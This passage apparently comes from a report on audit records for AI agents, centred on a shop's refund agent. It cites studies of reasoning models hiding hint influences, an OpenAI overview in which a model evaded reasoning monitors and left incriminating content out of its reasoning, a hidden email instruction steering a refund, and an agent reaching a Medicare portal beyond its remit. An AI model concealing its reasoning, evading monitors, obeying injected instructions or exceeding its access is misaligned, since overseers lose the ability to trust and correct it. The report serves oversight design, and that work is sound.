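### The gate's reason and the model's motive

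The record for request A shows why the gate allowed a refund of 480 euros, but not why the agent proposed it. The rule results would be the same whether the agent proposed the refund because the customer returned the goods, because it misread the order, or because an email contained a hidden instruction. The recorded source of each argument can narrow the possibilities, but it doesn't establish what made the model act.

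A model's written reasoning may reveal influences that its answer leaves out, but it can omit them too. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion, alongside multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4 per cent of them, words related to the hint appeared in the thinking but not in the answer, and in 11.8 per cent they appeared in neither. The share of cases with such words only in the thinking ranged from 20 to 95 per cent across models.

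An audit trail that keeps only the agent's final explanation would therefore miss many of these influences. Keeping the thinking as well would capture more of them. But Young searched for keywords, which can miss a paraphrase, and a model can mention a professor without admitting that it followed one. Young also cites a 2025 study by Anthropic in which reasoning models disclosed some kinds of hint as little as 25 per cent of the time. However, an earlier study described in *Lie to Me* (2026) found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning, though it tested only one kind of hint.

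Newer models' written reasoning may be less revealing. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), the model has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests it evaded the monitors that read this reasoning. OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring in most of the tests behind these findings, so they show what it can do, not what it usually does. OpenAI also reports that Astra follows security restrictions better than its predecessor and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a large simulation. If those flags depended partly on the model's written reasoning, some of the drop could be because the model revealed less there, though OpenAI's other tests also point to better behaviour.

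The shop should store the model's reasoning as a statement by the model, separate from the gate's reasons. To find out whether an email caused a refund, the shop can rerun the agent many times with and without the email and compare how often it proposes the payment. This comparison is stronger evidence than the agent's own explanation, provided the shop has kept the same model, instructions and tools. The gate can block a payment to the wrong account without any information about why the agent proposed it.

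### Paperwork instead of prevention

Critics object that companies may treat a good log as a substitute for stopping bad actions. The ISACA article argues that proof comes after the fact, and that a company governs its AI only if it can step in before the damage is done. The Hugging Face breach supports this, since OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert two weeks earlier and the test continued.

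The objection holds for a company that only logs. But a gate that enforces its rules blocks an action and records the reason in the same step, and the fifth test checks that it does both. Some prevention also depends on records, such as the running total in Pandey and colleagues' calendar test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises companies that use agents to run monitoring and alerts on their audit data. Such alerts help only if someone has the authority to stop the agent and uses it.

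### Records that can be used against their owner

A company also has an incentive to record less if regulators, customers or courts can use its records against it. For example, OpenAI's own records revealed its agent's access to the Australian Medicare portal, and the company then had to answer for it at a parliamentary hearing. There seem to be no published measurements of how often companies record less about their agents for this reason.

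The best reply is that missing records cause problems too. If a customer disputes a refusal, a shop without a decision record can't show which rule it applied. The customer, the bank and the payment system have their own records, so the shop would still face the complaint, but with less evidence to answer it. Where the law requires logs, the shop has to keep them, although Article 12 of the AI Act leaves plenty of room for vague ones.

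This reply is weaker for a company that knows its conduct was bad, because a full record would only make its position worse. Regulators could name the fields a company must keep and penalise missing records as a separate breach. They shouldn't assume that every payment without a record was improper, since a failed disk can also destroy a log. Zhao suggests that guidance should require a second system, such as a gateway or an authorisation server, to also record every important kind of action. This works best when another organisation runs the second system, because the company then can't decide how much that system records.
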